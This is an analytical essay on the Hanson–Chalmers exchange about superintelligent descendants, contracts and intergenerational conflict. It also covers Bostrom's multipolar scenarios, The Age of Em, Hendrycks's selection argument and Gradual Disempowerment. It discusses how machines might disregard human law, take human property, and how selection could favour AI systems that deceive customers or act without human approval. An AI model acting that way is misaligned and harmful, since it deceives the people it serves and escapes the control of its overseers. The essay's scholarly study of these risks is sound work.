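Hanson also stretches the word "generation." Among people, a generation depends on birth date. In his article the newer generations are the more superintelligent ones, so a person born in 2100 could belong to an older generation than a machine built in 2090. That person would be in the weaker position from birth, rather than after decades of being young and strong.

Hanson starts with the competition between overlapping generations for natural and social resources. Children begin at the mercy of adults. Old people bargain from a weak position, because their abilities have declined and later generations tend to be more capable anyway. The young may then show old people less deference than they would like, and in the extreme might exterminate them. Natural selection has given people enough empathy for infants and elderly relatives to keep the species going, but not enough to stop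 them from killing infants, the old and unrelated people when resources run very short. In modern economies people also protect themselves by saving in their most capable years and living on the money later. In rich countries strangers usually keep the promises this involves, though Hanson admits that crime, fraud, taxes and hyperinflation sometimes eat into the savings.

Generations can conflict over behaviour even after the older one has died. Older generations want younger ones to remember and honour them and to stay loyal to their clan, religion, nation or customs. But behaviour drifts at random and adapts to new circumstances, and culture has recently changed very fast. Hanson thought most of our ancestors from a few centuries ago would dislike many of the changes in our loyalties. While both generations are alive, they can settle these differences much as they settle disputes over resources.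 After the older generation dies, its influence depends on what it arranged beforehand. It usually relies on indoctrination, whose effect can fade quickly.

Hanson then sorts Chalmers's worries as follows.

| What worries Chalmers | Kind of conflict | Hanson's human parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that compete with us and don't defer to us | resources | old people who want the young to treat them well |
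| Extinction | resources | a younger generation that exterminates the old |
| Isolation | resources | life in a retirement community |
| Inferiority | resources | living closely among more capable young people |
| Powerful machines with the wrong values | conduct | young people who drop their elders' religion, customs and norms |

Some rows fit better than others. The competition in the first row is "over objects of value", a phrase Chalmers uses when discussing machines that want the same things we do. Hanson could have used this to support his earlier point that shared tastes create rivalry.

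On isolation and inferiority, Hanson suggests that Chalmers wants his own generation always to have the highest capacity of any generation present. This is unfair to Chalmers, who asks only that we be peers of the machines and proposes that we get there by becoming superintelligent too. No human generation has ever been able to upgrade itself to match a younger one. Part of Chalmers's worry about inferiority is also that our lives would matter less, which has little to do with resources, so a pension would not help.

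The last row is the weakest. Chalmers says that if an AI+ is neutral about some of our values, we can't expect the world to conform to them in the long run. Hanson ends his quotation there and compares the worry to an elder's regret over lost customs. In the next sentence, Chalmers gives his example of the machine that values science, where he did not expect humans to survive, and most people would count that as more than a change of customs. It is a conflict over resources that turns deadly because of what one side values, so Hanson's two kinds of conflict are not as separate as his sorting requires.

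### Retirement and bequest contracts

As a remedy, Hanson proposes strong legal enforcement of two sorts of contract. Retirement contracts deal with resources by letting people save for the years when they will be weak. Bequest contracts deal with conduct by letting people pay younger people to keep certain loyalties. Hanson does not describe a bequest contract in detail, but a woman might, for example, leave a fund that pays a yearly income to each great-grandchild who keeps up the family's religion, and pays a charity whenever one of them gives it up. The heirs would be free to leave the religion, but they would lose the income, and the charity would have a reason to check.

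The payments can be cheap because interest compounds. At 5 per cent a year after inflation, one pound becomes about 130 pounds in a century and about 17,000 in two. This is why Hanson says that typical interest rates give older generations enormous amounts to pay with. But the price of loyalty will also rise, because richer heirs need a larger sum before they will change how they live. An economy that doubles every fifteen years grows by 4.7 per cent a year. If the heirs' incomes grow as fast, payments from a fund that earns 5 per cent will be only slightly more persuasive after a century than they were at the start. The fund can also pay only for behaviour that somebody can observe, such as attendance at a place of worship, so it can't pay for belief.

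Hanson argues that much more powerful descendants would have an incentive to keep paying pensions and honouring bequests, because these contracts would rest on the same law as all others. Descendants who broke them would have reason to fear that other contracts would start to unravel, and larger social orders depend on contracts. For this to work, the practice has to be old and ordinary by the time the machines inherit it. He therefore wanted courts to enforce such contracts simply, consistently and for everyone, so that breaking them would look like an attack on contract law itself.

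Hanson's own article contains evidence against this. He notes that the law now enforces few bequest terms of this kind, out of a distaste for "dead hands" controlling future generations. English and American judges have traditionally applied a rule against perpetuities, which strikes down gifts that might take effect only long after everyone alive at the time has died. Yet people don't trust mortgages less because a court has refused to enforce an eccentric will. A legal system can evidently refuse to enforce one kind of promise and still enforce the rest, so our descendants could presumably reject some of our terms without undermining other contracts.

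The distaste is also easy to understand. The dead can't renegotiate when circumstances change, and a condition that made sense in 1850 may do harm now. The heirs whom the conditions would bind are also the people who would have to change the law. If we enforced such conditions consistently, we could hold machines to our wishes only by living under our great-grandparents' wishes too, and few people would accept that.

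Readers of *Chalmers Reply #2*, the Overcoming Bias post in which Hanson announced the article, found other weak points. One noted that hyperinflation could wipe out all inherited wealth, leaving humans to live on what they could earn. Hanson had listed hyperinflation himself, and it would destroy debts and pensions fixed in money but not land or shares, which partly answers the objection. The same reader's other example is harder to answer. Oxygen corrodes metal and feeds fires, so 100 trillion machines might vote to remove it from the atmosphere. Without breaking any contract, they could subsidise oxygen for life for every existing being that needs it and make later ones, including our grandchildren, pay the market price.

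Hanson did not claim that his remedy would always work, and he cited Chalmers's footnote about ants and the law on this point. Chalmers doubted that people would have enough to pay with or that the machines would have much reason to respect human law. Still, enforcing contracts seemed to Hanson "far easier, safer and more workable" than pursuing provably friendly AI, which he thought would need strict control and regimentation even to attempt. Contract enforcement also had many successful historical analogies to build on. *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”* reproduces a companion comment from the same dispute, on work by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon.

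The comparison makes contracts look better than they should, for two reasons. First, proof was only Chalmers's ideal, and his practical advice was much more modest. Second, the historical analogies support one half of the remedy better than the other. Pensions have a good record in rich countries, but paying people to keep old loyalties has hardly any record because, as Hanson says, the law won't enforce it.

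### Three differences that Hanson grants

Near the end of the article, Hanson says there may be something new to say about conflict between generations if it concerns how the future would differ from the past. He names three plausible differences and gives a sentence to each.

Copying minds might make a new generation's values more similar to those of the old, because a copy starts as an adult and not as a baby. That would make conflict milder, at least for each copy taken alone. The values of the whole population could still change quickly, for the reason Hanson gave in 1994.

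If people could encode values explicitly and transparently, indoctrination might become easier and more reliable. Parents can't inspect a child's loyalties or write them in, but makers could perhaps do both with a machine they programmed directly. Chalmers, however, doubted that direct programming would be the successful route to AI, and the other routes give makers less control. The difference between children and programmed machines also counts against Hanson's preference for contracts. If makers could set values reliably, they would have less need to pay anyone to keep a contract, and Chalmers's advice to take care over the first machines' values would look like the cheaper precaution.

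Hanson might have added empathy to his list. He credits it with keeping infants and the elderly alive before pensions, and a machine would have it only if somebody managed to build it in.

Finally, longer lives or faster growth might increase the number of generations alive at one time and the differences in their peak capacity. Hanson mentions this as one possibility among several, but his growth figures suggest it is more than a detail. Over an eighty-year life, the economy grew by about 6 per cent in the farming era, and it grows about fortyfold if it doubles every fifteen years. If it doubled every three months, it would grow a trillionfold in the first ten years of a person's retirement, unless it reached physical limits first. Hanson needs faster growth for ordinary history to produce superintelligence within centuries, and that growth would also make the old and the young differ more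 than any earlier generations that had to get along.

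## Chalmers's objection from unequal power and Hanson's answer, 2012

Later in 2012 Chalmers answered the symposium's 26 contributions in a single article, which gave Hanson's remedy one paragraph. Chalmers read Hanson as comparing the arrival of machines to that of a new generation whose elders want to keep their power, and as proposing that the elders pay for what they can no longer get by giving orders. Hanson had written more about resources and loyalties than about power, but the change of wording doesn't weaken his argument, since people without any power would soon lose both.

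Chalmers saw two problems with paying machines to respect our wishes. We might not have enough to pay them, because a payment works only if it is worth more to the machines than what they would gain by ignoring us, which could include everything we own. They might also have little incentive to respect human law, in which case contracts would not bind them. He blamed both problems on "the enormous differences in power between AI+ systems and humans", which have no equivalent between old and young people.

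Chalmers defines an AI+ as an AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. That alone would not give a machine enormous power, just as being the cleverest person alive doesn't give someone enormous power. The machine would also have to be very fast, exist in very large numbers, or soon be succeeded by something much cleverer. Chalmers doesn't say which of these he has in mind. Speed and numbers would be enough, and Hanson had predicted both in his work on emulations.

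Chalmers added that whether we have anything to offer the machines, and whether they respect the law, depends greatly on what they want. If their values are enough like ours, we may own things they would like, and they may have some reason to keep the legal system stable. But if their values are very different, the way people treat one another is little evidence of how machines would treat us. So even someone who follows Hanson's approach has to make sure that the machines' values "fall within an appropriate range".

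That is a much weaker demand than provably friendly AI, the ideal to which Hanson had compared his contracts. A machine that cared nothing for people could meet it if it wanted a dependable legal order for its own purposes. Chalmers was now asking for something close to the law-abiding robots that Hanson had preferred in 2009, but he expected that their makers would have to work to achieve it.

### What invaders did with their own contract law

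Chalmers doubted that even similar values would be enough to protect the weaker side, and gave the example of indigenous societies and their invaders. He spent only half a sentence on it, but it is the best historical evidence in the exchange. The invaders were human, wanted land and safety as the people already living there did, and understood promises.

Hanson had argued that powerful descendants would honour our contracts for fear that breaking them would unravel their own. American history contains a fairly direct test. A treaty of 1867 promised the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache that they would lose no more of their reservation unless three quarters of their adult men agreed. In 1900 Congress opened the land to settlers without the required signatures, and in 1903 the Supreme Court ruled, in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock*, that Congress had the power to break such treaties. American companies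 went on signing contracts with one another, because the ruling applied only to treaties with Native American tribes and everyone else could see that their own agreements were safe.

The example also causes some trouble for Chalmers, because it shows that similar values may achieve little. The Kiowa needed a Congress that cared what happened to them, or one that they could hurt. Hanson could have found some support in the same history. In the early eighteenth century the Iroquois bargained effectively with both the French and the British, because either empire might gain them as allies. They lost most of that advantage when Britain drove France out. Rivalry between stronger powers can protect a weaker group for a time, as long as that group can still help one side.

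### The chain of neighbours

Hanson replied in a blog post, *When Is "Soon"?*, which dates from 2012 or later because it quotes Chalmers's paragraph. He accused Chalmers of pretending that his argument was more general than it was. According to Hanson, Chalmers claimed to be discussing any great growth in intelligence within centuries, but when pressed he relied on a gap in power that makes sense only in something like a foom, the fast local takeoff that Yudkowsky expected.

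Hanson asked readers to imagine the same growth without a foom, with our descendants gradually becoming more capable and living faster, their technology and economy speeding up, and the gaps between generations shrinking. He thought events would follow the same pattern as before, only closer together, and he saw no reason why our descendants could not manage their conflicts as our ancestors managed theirs.

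Hanson granted that distant generations have always differed greatly in power, and that people have had little incentive to respect the wishes of long-dead ancestors. He argued that conflicts between generations stayed manageable mainly because adjacent generations, which were alive at the same time, had roughly comparable power, and that shared values "mattered much less". If each future generation is also comparable in power to its neighbours, he argued, it should be able to manage as well.

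However, even if each generation is about as powerful as the next, the first may be far weaker than the fiftieth. This has never mattered among people, because the first generation dies long before the fiftieth is born. Hanson's explanation of past peace therefore depends on human lifespans as well as on successive generations having similar power.

### Brains preserved in plastic

Hanson expected the reply that more generations will be alive at the same time in the future. He answered with a thought experiment in which the industrial revolution never happened and the economy still doubled only once in a thousand years. In this scenario, people could preserve brains in plastic at room temperature, which he called plastination, and revive them even millions of years later. A tiny fraction of each generation would be preserved this way and revived at some point during the next thousand generations.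 Hanson asked whether this would suddenly make conflict between generations unmanageable, so that people today would have to ensure that no later generation ever had the wrong values.

If a generation lasts 25 years, a thousand of them take 25,000 years, which is 25 doublings. The last sleepers to wake would find an economy about 34 million times as large as the one they left, although it would have grown by less than 2 per cent per generation. Most people would probably agree with Hanson that such a society could cope, so in this case a gap of the size Chalmers feared seems to do no great harm.

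The sleepers' case is easier than ours in several ways. The sleepers are few and own little that anyone needs, whereas billions of people will be awake and living on land when the machines arrive. The sleepers' hosts are human and might well pity a bewildered stranger. Any host might also be preserved in plastic one day, which gives her a selfish reason to want sleepers treated decently.

Hanson's question is also about whether the society can manage, while Chalmers worried about how the weaker party would fare. A society could manage its sleepers without trouble by never waking them, which would be bad for them. The last part of the question is also unfair to Chalmers, who had named permanent control over values only as an ideal.

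The hosts' selfish reason is the feature Hanson could use best, because machines would have generations too. Today's most powerful machine will soon be out of date, so it might want a custom of sparing those who are out of date.

### One woman and twenty-five generations of machines

A simple model shows when that hope is reasonable. Suppose a woman is 30 when the first generation of AI systems that match her capability arrives. For simplicity, capability is a single number, and it doubles with each generation. The second generation arrives after 16 years, the third after 8 more, and the next two after another 4 and 2. From then on, a new generation arrives every year. (If the gaps kept halving, infinitely many generations would arrive by the time she was 62.) She lives to 80 and stays as capable as she was at 30.

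| Her age | Newest generation | Years since the previous one | Its capability compared with hers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1st | none | equal |
| 46 | 2nd | 16 | 2 times |
| 54 | 3rd | 8 | 4 times |
| 58 | 4th | 4 | 8 times |
| 60 | 5th | 2 | 16 times |
| 70 | 15th | 1 | about 16,000 times |
| 80 | 25th | 1 | about 17 million times |

For comparison, suppose there were no machines, and each human generation came 25 years after the last and was twice as capable. A woman of 80 would then live alongside two younger generations of adults, and the younger of the two would be four times as capable as her own.

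Hanson's condition holds throughout the table, since no generation is more than twice as capable as the one before it. No machine suddenly emerges from a basement, and no project gets far ahead of its competitors. The woman still ends her life among machines 17 million times as capable as she is. Hanson had said that people like Chalmers should either admit that they were thinking of foom or explain how the same concerns arise without it. Here they arise without it because machine generations get shorter while human lives do not, so the oldest generation overlaps with all the others.

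In the companion comment on Muehlhauser and Salamon, which *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"* reproduces, Hanson argued that when change speeds up and lifespans stay constant or lengthen, overlapping generations differ more in both capacity and values. He was right to treat this as a general truth about accelerating change, but Chalmers's objection also depends on it.

Hanson made a similar point in *When Is “Soon”?*, where he argued that it is seldom enough to say that something will happen "soon". One should say that it will happen quickly compared with some other process that matters. He might not mind a cancer that progressed ten times faster than expected if other things, such as the search for a cure, went a hundred times faster. Sandberg (2018), who studied how faster computing affects human values and society, makes the same point more simply, noting that if everything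 sped up equally there would be no change. In the model, the arrival of new machines speeds up sixteenfold, but the woman's life does not speed up at all. If she could run as an emulation, her mind would speed up and improve along with the machines, which is roughly what Chalmers meant by integration, and the story would become Hanson's compressed history.

### Whether the older machines would protect her

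Comparable neighbours might still help her indirectly. Suppose every generation has the same number of members and power is proportional to capability. When the 25th generation arrives, the 24 older generations of machines together have almost as much power as it does, because capability doubles each time and 1 + 2 + 4 and so on always adds up to one less than the next number in the series. If each generation were only one and a half times as capable as the last, the older ones together would have about twice the power of the newest. If each were three times as capable, they would have about half. So the rough threshold for "comparable" is a factor of two. Below that factor, the older generations can restrain the newest if they act together, and they have a motive to do so, since each of them will be next in line.

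The humans, however, contribute one part in nearly 17 million to this alliance, and the machines would lose nothing by leaving them out. A rule that protected every outdated machine would give each machine all the security it wanted. Whether the rule also protected people would depend on how the machines framed it, and *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* shows that lawmakers can draw such lines precisely. The best argument for Hanson's position is that human and machine property would by then be too entangled to separate easily. He recommended something like this in 2010, when he advised using the same institutions for both.

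Machines may also have less motive than people to protect the old. People can't avoid ageing, but an AI system that can install its successor's improvements need never become outdated. Machines that expected to keep up this way would have little personal interest in rights for outdated ones.

### Living on savings while the economy doubles

Chalmers's worry that people will have too little to offer seems decisive when applied to labour, which will be worth very little once machines do everything better and more cheaply. But people can also own things, and collecting rent on them takes no skill.

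The table below is for an economy that doubles every year, which is slower than the doubling every few months that Hanson thought a new era might bring. One person has a job, no savings, and a wage that never changes. The others each start with £500,000 invested. The table gives each person's share of the economy's income or wealth, compared with their share at the start.

| Person | After 10 years | After 30 years |
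|---|---|---|
| Worker with a constant wage and no savings | 0.1 per cent | about a billionth |
| Saver whose return equals growth and who spends nothing | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Saver whose wealth doubles only every 15 months | 25 per cent | 1.6 per cent |
| Saver whose return equals growth and who spends £25,000 a year | 90 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Saver whose return equals growth and who spends 5 per cent of her wealth each year | 60 per cent | 21 per cent |

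The worker's share becomes negligible within a decade. A saver whose money grows as fast as the economy keeps her share indefinitely, however clever the machines become. The saver whose wealth doubles every 15 months loses share steadily, although she would own more than £8 trillion after 30 years. A smaller share matters when she wants something scarce that others also want.

The saver who spends £25,000 a year loses only about a tenth of her share in total. Her spending is a twentieth of her wealth in the first year and about a fortieth in the next, and the fraction roughly halves every year after that. If the economy and her investments had instead grown by 5 per cent a year, the same spending would have used up her whole return, and her share would have halved about every 14 years. Fast growth makes retirement more affordable, which is a point in Hanson's favour.

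Living stops being cheap for her if the price of what she needs rises with the economy. Food takes land and energy, and machines may need both. The last row of the table shows a retired woman whose living costs take 5 per cent of her wealth every year. Her share also halves about every 14 years, even though her investments do as well as anybody's.

There are also reasons to expect returns to lag. *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts* summarises a 1998 paper in which Hanson distinguished two modes of growth. In the familiar slow mode, human impatience limits the rate of return, because people want a reward for putting off spending. In the fast mode, the world's wealth limits investment. If investors in that mode reinvest nearly everything, as machines that don't spend money on holidays could, the economy grows almost as fast as their wealth, and people who live off part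 of their returns fall behind those who don't.

People would also struggle to manage their own investments in an economy that doubled several times while they were deciding what to do. They would have to employ machines to do it, pay whatever fee the machines charged, and rely on accounts they could not check. The result in the third row of the table requires only a fee large enough to lengthen the doubling time by three months.

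Even with these drawbacks, the savings example answers part of Chalmers's objection. Humans who owned a good share of the world at the start would have plenty to offer long after their labour became worthless, provided that the machines enforced property rights. Without enforcement, their wealth would be a reason to rob them. Hanson had a weaker reply to the worry that the machines might not respect the law. His remedy also does nothing for people who reach the new era without savings.

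### Farmers, foragers and the demand for land

Hanson had touched on the fate of slower societies earlier in 2012, in *Hutter on Singularity*, a post about the AI researcher Marcus Hutter's contribution to the symposium. Hutter imagined a society of computers that turns more and more matter into computers. Outsiders would soon have to compete with it for resources, and their only option would probably be to flee until there was nowhere left to go. Hutter also thought intelligent contact between the two sides would become impossible after a brief period.

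Hanson answered both claims with historical examples. Foragers found farming societies hard to understand, as farmers did industrial cities, but understanding faded gradually without becoming impossible at any definite point. On resources, he conceded that farmers displaced foragers quickly, at least as measured in doublings of the farming economy. But industry has taken over much less land, and farming can continue through many doublings of the industrial economy. He saw no reason to expect machines to displace old uses of land quickly if land is not central to their production.

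The foragers in this comparison are, in many places, the indigenous societies Chalmers had in mind. Whether humans end up like the foragers or like the farmers would then depend on how much land the machines need. The survival of farming is not very reassuring, because industrial workers have a reason to keep farms going that machines lack, since machines need energy but not food.

One reader of the post expected machines to want the Earth's surface for generating electricity and for cooling. Another replied that solar panels can stand on much cheaper land that is too poor for wheat, so machines might leave good farmland alone. That is sensible while there is poor land to spare. If solar panels covered one per cent of the land and their area doubled whenever the economy did, they would cover all of it in fewer than seven doublings. If the economy doubled every year, the farmland would be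 safe for a few years. Machines could leave it alone for much longer if they became far more efficient or moved their industry off the Earth.

### What would decide the question

Chalmers's objection assumes that the machines people live alongside will be far more powerful than people, and that institutions cannot protect the weaker side unless the stronger side's values support them. The growth rates in Hanson's own work are enough to create this gap in power, as long as human lives and minds do not speed up too, so the objection does not require one machine to outgrow the world over a weekend.

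Hanson's argument requires that neighbouring generations remain comparable and that the peace between neighbours extend to a generation that no longer has any. He defended the first claim, but his only argument for the second was the case of the preserved brains, in which the hosts are human. He admitted in the same post that there may be scenarios where one should care about descendants' values, and that traditional ways of managing these conflicts may not be fully satisfactory. Since Chalmers had asked only for values within an appropriate range, the two were closer on practical advice than the tone of the post suggests.

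Further evidence could help show whether neighbours remain comparable. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he would be influenced by examples of big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, and especially by evidence of important architectural differences between human brains and those of other primates. Such evidence would make a foom more likely. But finding none would not answer Chalmers, because the woman in the model ends up 17 million times weaker than the newest machines without any lumpy innovation.

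## Emulations and competing minds: from Bostrom and The Age of Em to gradual disempowerment, 2004 to 2025

Hanson and Chalmers argued about how much more powerful our descendants might be, but in that exchange neither described a society of such descendants. Others have tried to, and Hanson wrote a book about one. In these accounts, many minds compete for work and resources, and no machine seizes the world. The writers ask what this competition does to the competitors and to people who can no longer compete.

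### What competition might weed out

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, published "The Future of Human Evolution" in 2004. He questioned the common assumption that evolution tends towards better kinds of life. It has led from microbes to us, but he thought that trend might not continue. He described two futures in which life keeps growing more complex and capable while everything we care about disappears.

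In one of Bostrom's two futures, uploaded people can replace parts of their minds with specialised modules that calculate, plan or talk better than the originals, and those who replace more earn more. Each replacement looks sensible to the person making it, but the process could end in an immensely productive economy where nobody is conscious. In the other future, minds stay conscious but give up whatever doesn't pay, including humour, love, games and art. Art may survive today partly because it advertises the artist's talent and wealth, which Bostrom suggested an auditor might one day certify more cheaply.

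A small handicap would be enough to leave one group of minds far behind another. Suppose two groups start out equally rich. The workers reinvest everything, while the hobbyists spend a little on pleasure, so their wealth doubles only nine times for every ten times the workers' wealth doubles. After ten doublings of the workers' wealth, the hobbyists are half as rich as the workers. After a hundred, they are about a thousandth as rich. Reaching that point takes 1,500 years if the workers' wealth doubles every fifteen years, but only a little over eight years if it doubles every month.

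The hobbyists in this example are still getting richer. Bostrom distinguished between losing one's share of the world and dying out, and a group's share can shrink for a long time without the group dying out. The danger comes when expansion slows and everybody has to bid for the same resources. Moving into space only postpones this, because the volume a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, whereas a population of copies can grow exponentially.

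Hanson's contracts would not help the hobbyists, since nobody has broken a promise to them. A country that taxed its workers to support its hobbyists would fall behind countries that didn't. Bostrom argued that under some conditions the only remedy is a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level. If one authority made the rules for everyone, no rival could profit by ignoring them. The authority might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a machine. It would have to exist before the minds it was meant to restrain became too strong, and nobody outside it could correct its mistakes.

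### The price of a substitute

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has a chapter on multipolar scenarios, in which no single agent takes over the world. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's notes on the first part of the chapter, he assumed that cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, that governments regulate little and that the law protects property well. Wages then fall to about the price of the substitute, which may be less than a person needs to live on. His precedent is the horse, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 2 million by the early 1950s.

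The owners of capital would receive all the income, which would be very large. If every new mind can draw on a common pool, the minds that copy themselves most will multiply until the pool barely supports anyone. That need not happen if whoever makes a copy has to provide for it.

Bostrom thought that even people with savings might end up poor, as "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living", surrounded by medicines and virtual worlds they couldn't afford. *Superintelligence 18*, the notes on the middle part of the chapter, replies that people who own some capital should do quite well unless they lose too much of it to theft or trickery, or have too many children. That seems right on Bostrom's assumptions, since he stipulated that property is safe. Hanson and Chalmers disagreed about whether it would stay safe.

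Bostrom was just as concerned about the new minds. Employers might copy a worker for one task and then switch the copy off, and they might prefer workers who enjoy serving. If consciousness did not help anyone earn a wage, competition could remove it too. He compared the result to a Disneyland without children.

### A society of copies

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) described a multipolar world in much more detail and found much less to regret in it. An "em", short for emulation, is what his 1994 article called an upload. He assumed cheap ems, competitive markets and few regulations, then used standard economics, physics and other sciences to work out the consequences.

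Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the cost of running an em once about a thousand people have been scanned and their copies compete for jobs. Thomas Malthus had predicted in 1798 that growing populations would keep wages near subsistence. The economist Bryan Caplan, who disliked much else in the book, agreed with Hanson about wages. In *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, published on Bet On It, he called Malthus's model a "colossal failure" for human beings but thought it would apply to minds that owners can copy like software.

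Ems would be poor, but they would not go hungry or fall ill, and they would spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings. They would work perhaps twelve hours of each day as they experience it. Most would be "spurs", copies that an em makes for a short task and ends or retires when the task is done. As in 1994, Hanson expects ems to mind this very little. Reason's review, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, quoted his claim that deleting a copy a few hours old is "a rather small loss" and added, "Really?" A copy that expects to end in an hour might well share that doubt. Hanson answers that competition favours people who don't mind, so ems who objected would soon be rare.

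Running an em twice as fast costs about twice as much over a very wide range of speeds, and Hanson's typical em thinks a thousand times as fast as a person. He expects the economy to double every few weeks, based on past jumps in growth and the time factories take to produce their own mass. He expects the era to last only a year or two. The table uses a doubling time of three weeks and an era of two years.

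| Who | Speed | How long one doubling seems | How long the era seems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical working em | 1,000 times human | about 57 years | 2,000 years |
| Ordinary person | human | 3 weeks | 2 years |
| Em retired at a very slow speed | a thousandth of human | half an hour | about 18 hours |

A working em would see its economy grow more slowly than we see ours grow now. Successive generations of ems would be close in ability and have plenty of time to adjust to each other, much as in the compressed history Hanson had described in his reply to Chalmers. The growth would seem explosive only to slower minds, including all ordinary humans.

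### Humans in retirement

In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that all humans would quickly have to retire. Collectively they would be rich and getting richer, though their share of the world's wealth would fall. Ems would crowd into a few dense cities and leave people the rest of the Earth, "at least for a while". He expected ems to feel gratitude towards humans but not respect. They might treat humans as we treat today's retired people, "who we rarely kill or steal from". He said this part of the forecast was less certain than the rest because humans would be marginal to the em world.

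On Econlib in 2016, Caplan called Hanson's word "marginal" a bizarre way to describe people who live in comfort on their investments. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on Bet On It, he estimated that only about 2 per cent of the book concerns them, though he thought the scenario very bright once one sets aside its lurid language. Caplan's complaint is fair if "marginal" means badly off, but Hanson's word is accurate if it means having no say. Hanson thinks that giving every em one vote would work badly and that ems might instead weight votes by speed. If they counted human votes on the same scale, a person would have a thousandth of a typical em's vote. People would then depend almost entirely on the goodwill of ems, or on ems finding the law that protects human property useful.

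### Which human values would last

Ems would begin with human values, but competition would favour some ems over others. Hanson expects the successful ems to be smart, conscientious and agreeable, and more often married and religious than people are now. Most would have a subjective age of fifty or more. Poverty would also move them back towards the values of farmers, so they would care more about honour, order, hierarchy and work, and less about leisure, travel and variety. In his view, wealth has let people in industrial societies drift towards the easier attitudes of foragers, and this can't last.

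Caplan disagreed that values change so much between eras. He found Shakespeare's characters more credible than those in modern fiction and thought human nature was largely constant. The two views are partly compatible. Even if human nature is much the same in every century, people vary widely within each one, so copying a few of them billions of times can produce a very unusual society. Caplan himself thought employers would choose robot-like people to copy, which would leave little reason to discuss the love lives of ems.

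Bostrom's mindless economy would follow from this competition if ems could swap out parts of their minds. Hanson assumes they can't, and allows only a limited set of tweaks, because brains are very complex and scientists understand them poorly. Interest in art, sex or parenting might weaken, but he thinks ems are unlikely to lose any large human capacity altogether. Features that support social life, or that we share with most mammals, would last longest. The difference between the two forecasts therefore depends largely on how soon somebody learns to redesign a brain.

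### Whether ems are the best case for the comparison

Ems are more like children than any other machines in this debate. A new em remembers a human childhood and loves particular people, so Hanson could call ems descendants without relying on the loose sense of the word that he used in 2012.

Hanson thinks ems would also grow old, because any mind becomes inflexible as it adapts to its circumstances. After a few centuries of experience, an em could no longer compete with younger ones and would have to retire, living on investments and running at a slow, cheap speed. This gives the strong a reason to protect the outdated, which Hanson's reply to Chalmers had lacked. An em, like a young person, would know that it would one day be slow and unproductive, so it would want a law that protects slow property owners. Hanson again advised people to mix em and human institutions, which would make it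 harder to write such a law for retired ems and leave out humans.

Even for ems, the comparison fails in other ways. Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of about a thousand people, or roughly one person in eight million. Most old people have younger relatives who may speak up for them, but nearly everyone alive when ems arrived would have no em descendants. Early scans would also destroy the brains they copied, so the first ems would never meet the people they came from.

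The protection might not last long either. Hanson concedes that instability in em civilisation limits the life expectancy of both slow retirees and humans. If the era lasts two years, a person who is 40 when it starts will be 42 when something else replaces it. He offers no similar reassurance about what comes next. The reviewer at Bayesian Investor thought *The Age of Em* (2016) was too conservative to tackle the more unusual minds that might follow.

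That reviewer was also least sure of Hanson's assumption that human-level intelligence is hard to understand. Hanson had expected ems to arrive when other kinds of AI were less than halfway to human ability. Since then AI companies have built very capable systems by training them on data, and nobody has emulated a human brain. Unlike ems, these systems are not copies of particular people and have no childhood memories.

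### Selection among machines that were never human

"Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans", a 2023 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, considers what competition would do to machines of this kind. Natural selection needs variation, some way of passing traits on, and differences in how well the variants spread, none of which requires genes or sex. Developers build many different AI systems and base new ones on old ones, and companies and armies adopt whichever work best.

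Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish systems, meaning those that behave in ways that spread their own traits at the expense of others, whatever they feel. A company whose AI deceives customers without being caught may beat one whose AI is honest, and a general who lets his AI act without approval may beat one who doesn't. Companies and generals hand more work and authority to AIs because a rival will if they don't.

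He also examined why animals and people cooperate despite natural selection. Organisms help their relatives, but an AI system's closest relatives are other AI systems. Organisms also return favours, but people may soon have few to offer, as Chalmers had objected. Hanson had credited natural selection with giving people some empathy for their elderly relatives, but among machines it seems more likely to produce loyalty to other machines.

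An obvious objection is that people do the selecting. Breeders made dogs friendly, and customers might likewise buy only AI systems that are kind to them. This works as long as the buyers are people and can tell real kindness from a good imitation. Hendrycks didn't think selection made the outcome certain. He recommended designing the systems' motives carefully, limiting what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation. But a developer who adopts these measures has to pay for them while competitors may not, which is the same problem that led Bostrom to the singleton.

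### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that people could lose control of their future even if no AI system ever seeks power. Economies, states and cultures now give people roughly what they want, and the authors offer two explanations. One is that people steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other, which they consider more important and easier to overlook, is that the systems can't run without people. The rest of the argument goes like this:

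1. AI systems become better and cheaper than people at most work, including the work of managing and deciding.
2. Firms and governments that keep people in these roles lose ground to those that don't.
3. Owners and officials can then neglect people at little cost to themselves, and people have less money and fewer strikes with which to object.
4. Weakness in one system spreads to the others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers use the profits to influence laws and opinion.

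The clearest example is government, which depends on its citizens for taxes and so has a reason to educate them and keep them productive. It also depends on them as soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. If AI systems generate the revenue and do the policing, the government no longer depends on its citizens in either way, even if the constitution stays the same and people go on voting.

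As evidence, "Gradual Disempowerment" cites rentier states, whose governments live mainly on oil or similar income and tend to be less answerable to their people. The evidence is real but less general than the argument needs. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it still is one. That suggests well-established institutions can survive when a government depends somewhat less on its people, which supports Hanson's hope that old and ordinary legal habits will hold. But the Norwegian government still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and army, so its case doesn't show what would happen if a government didn't need its people at all.

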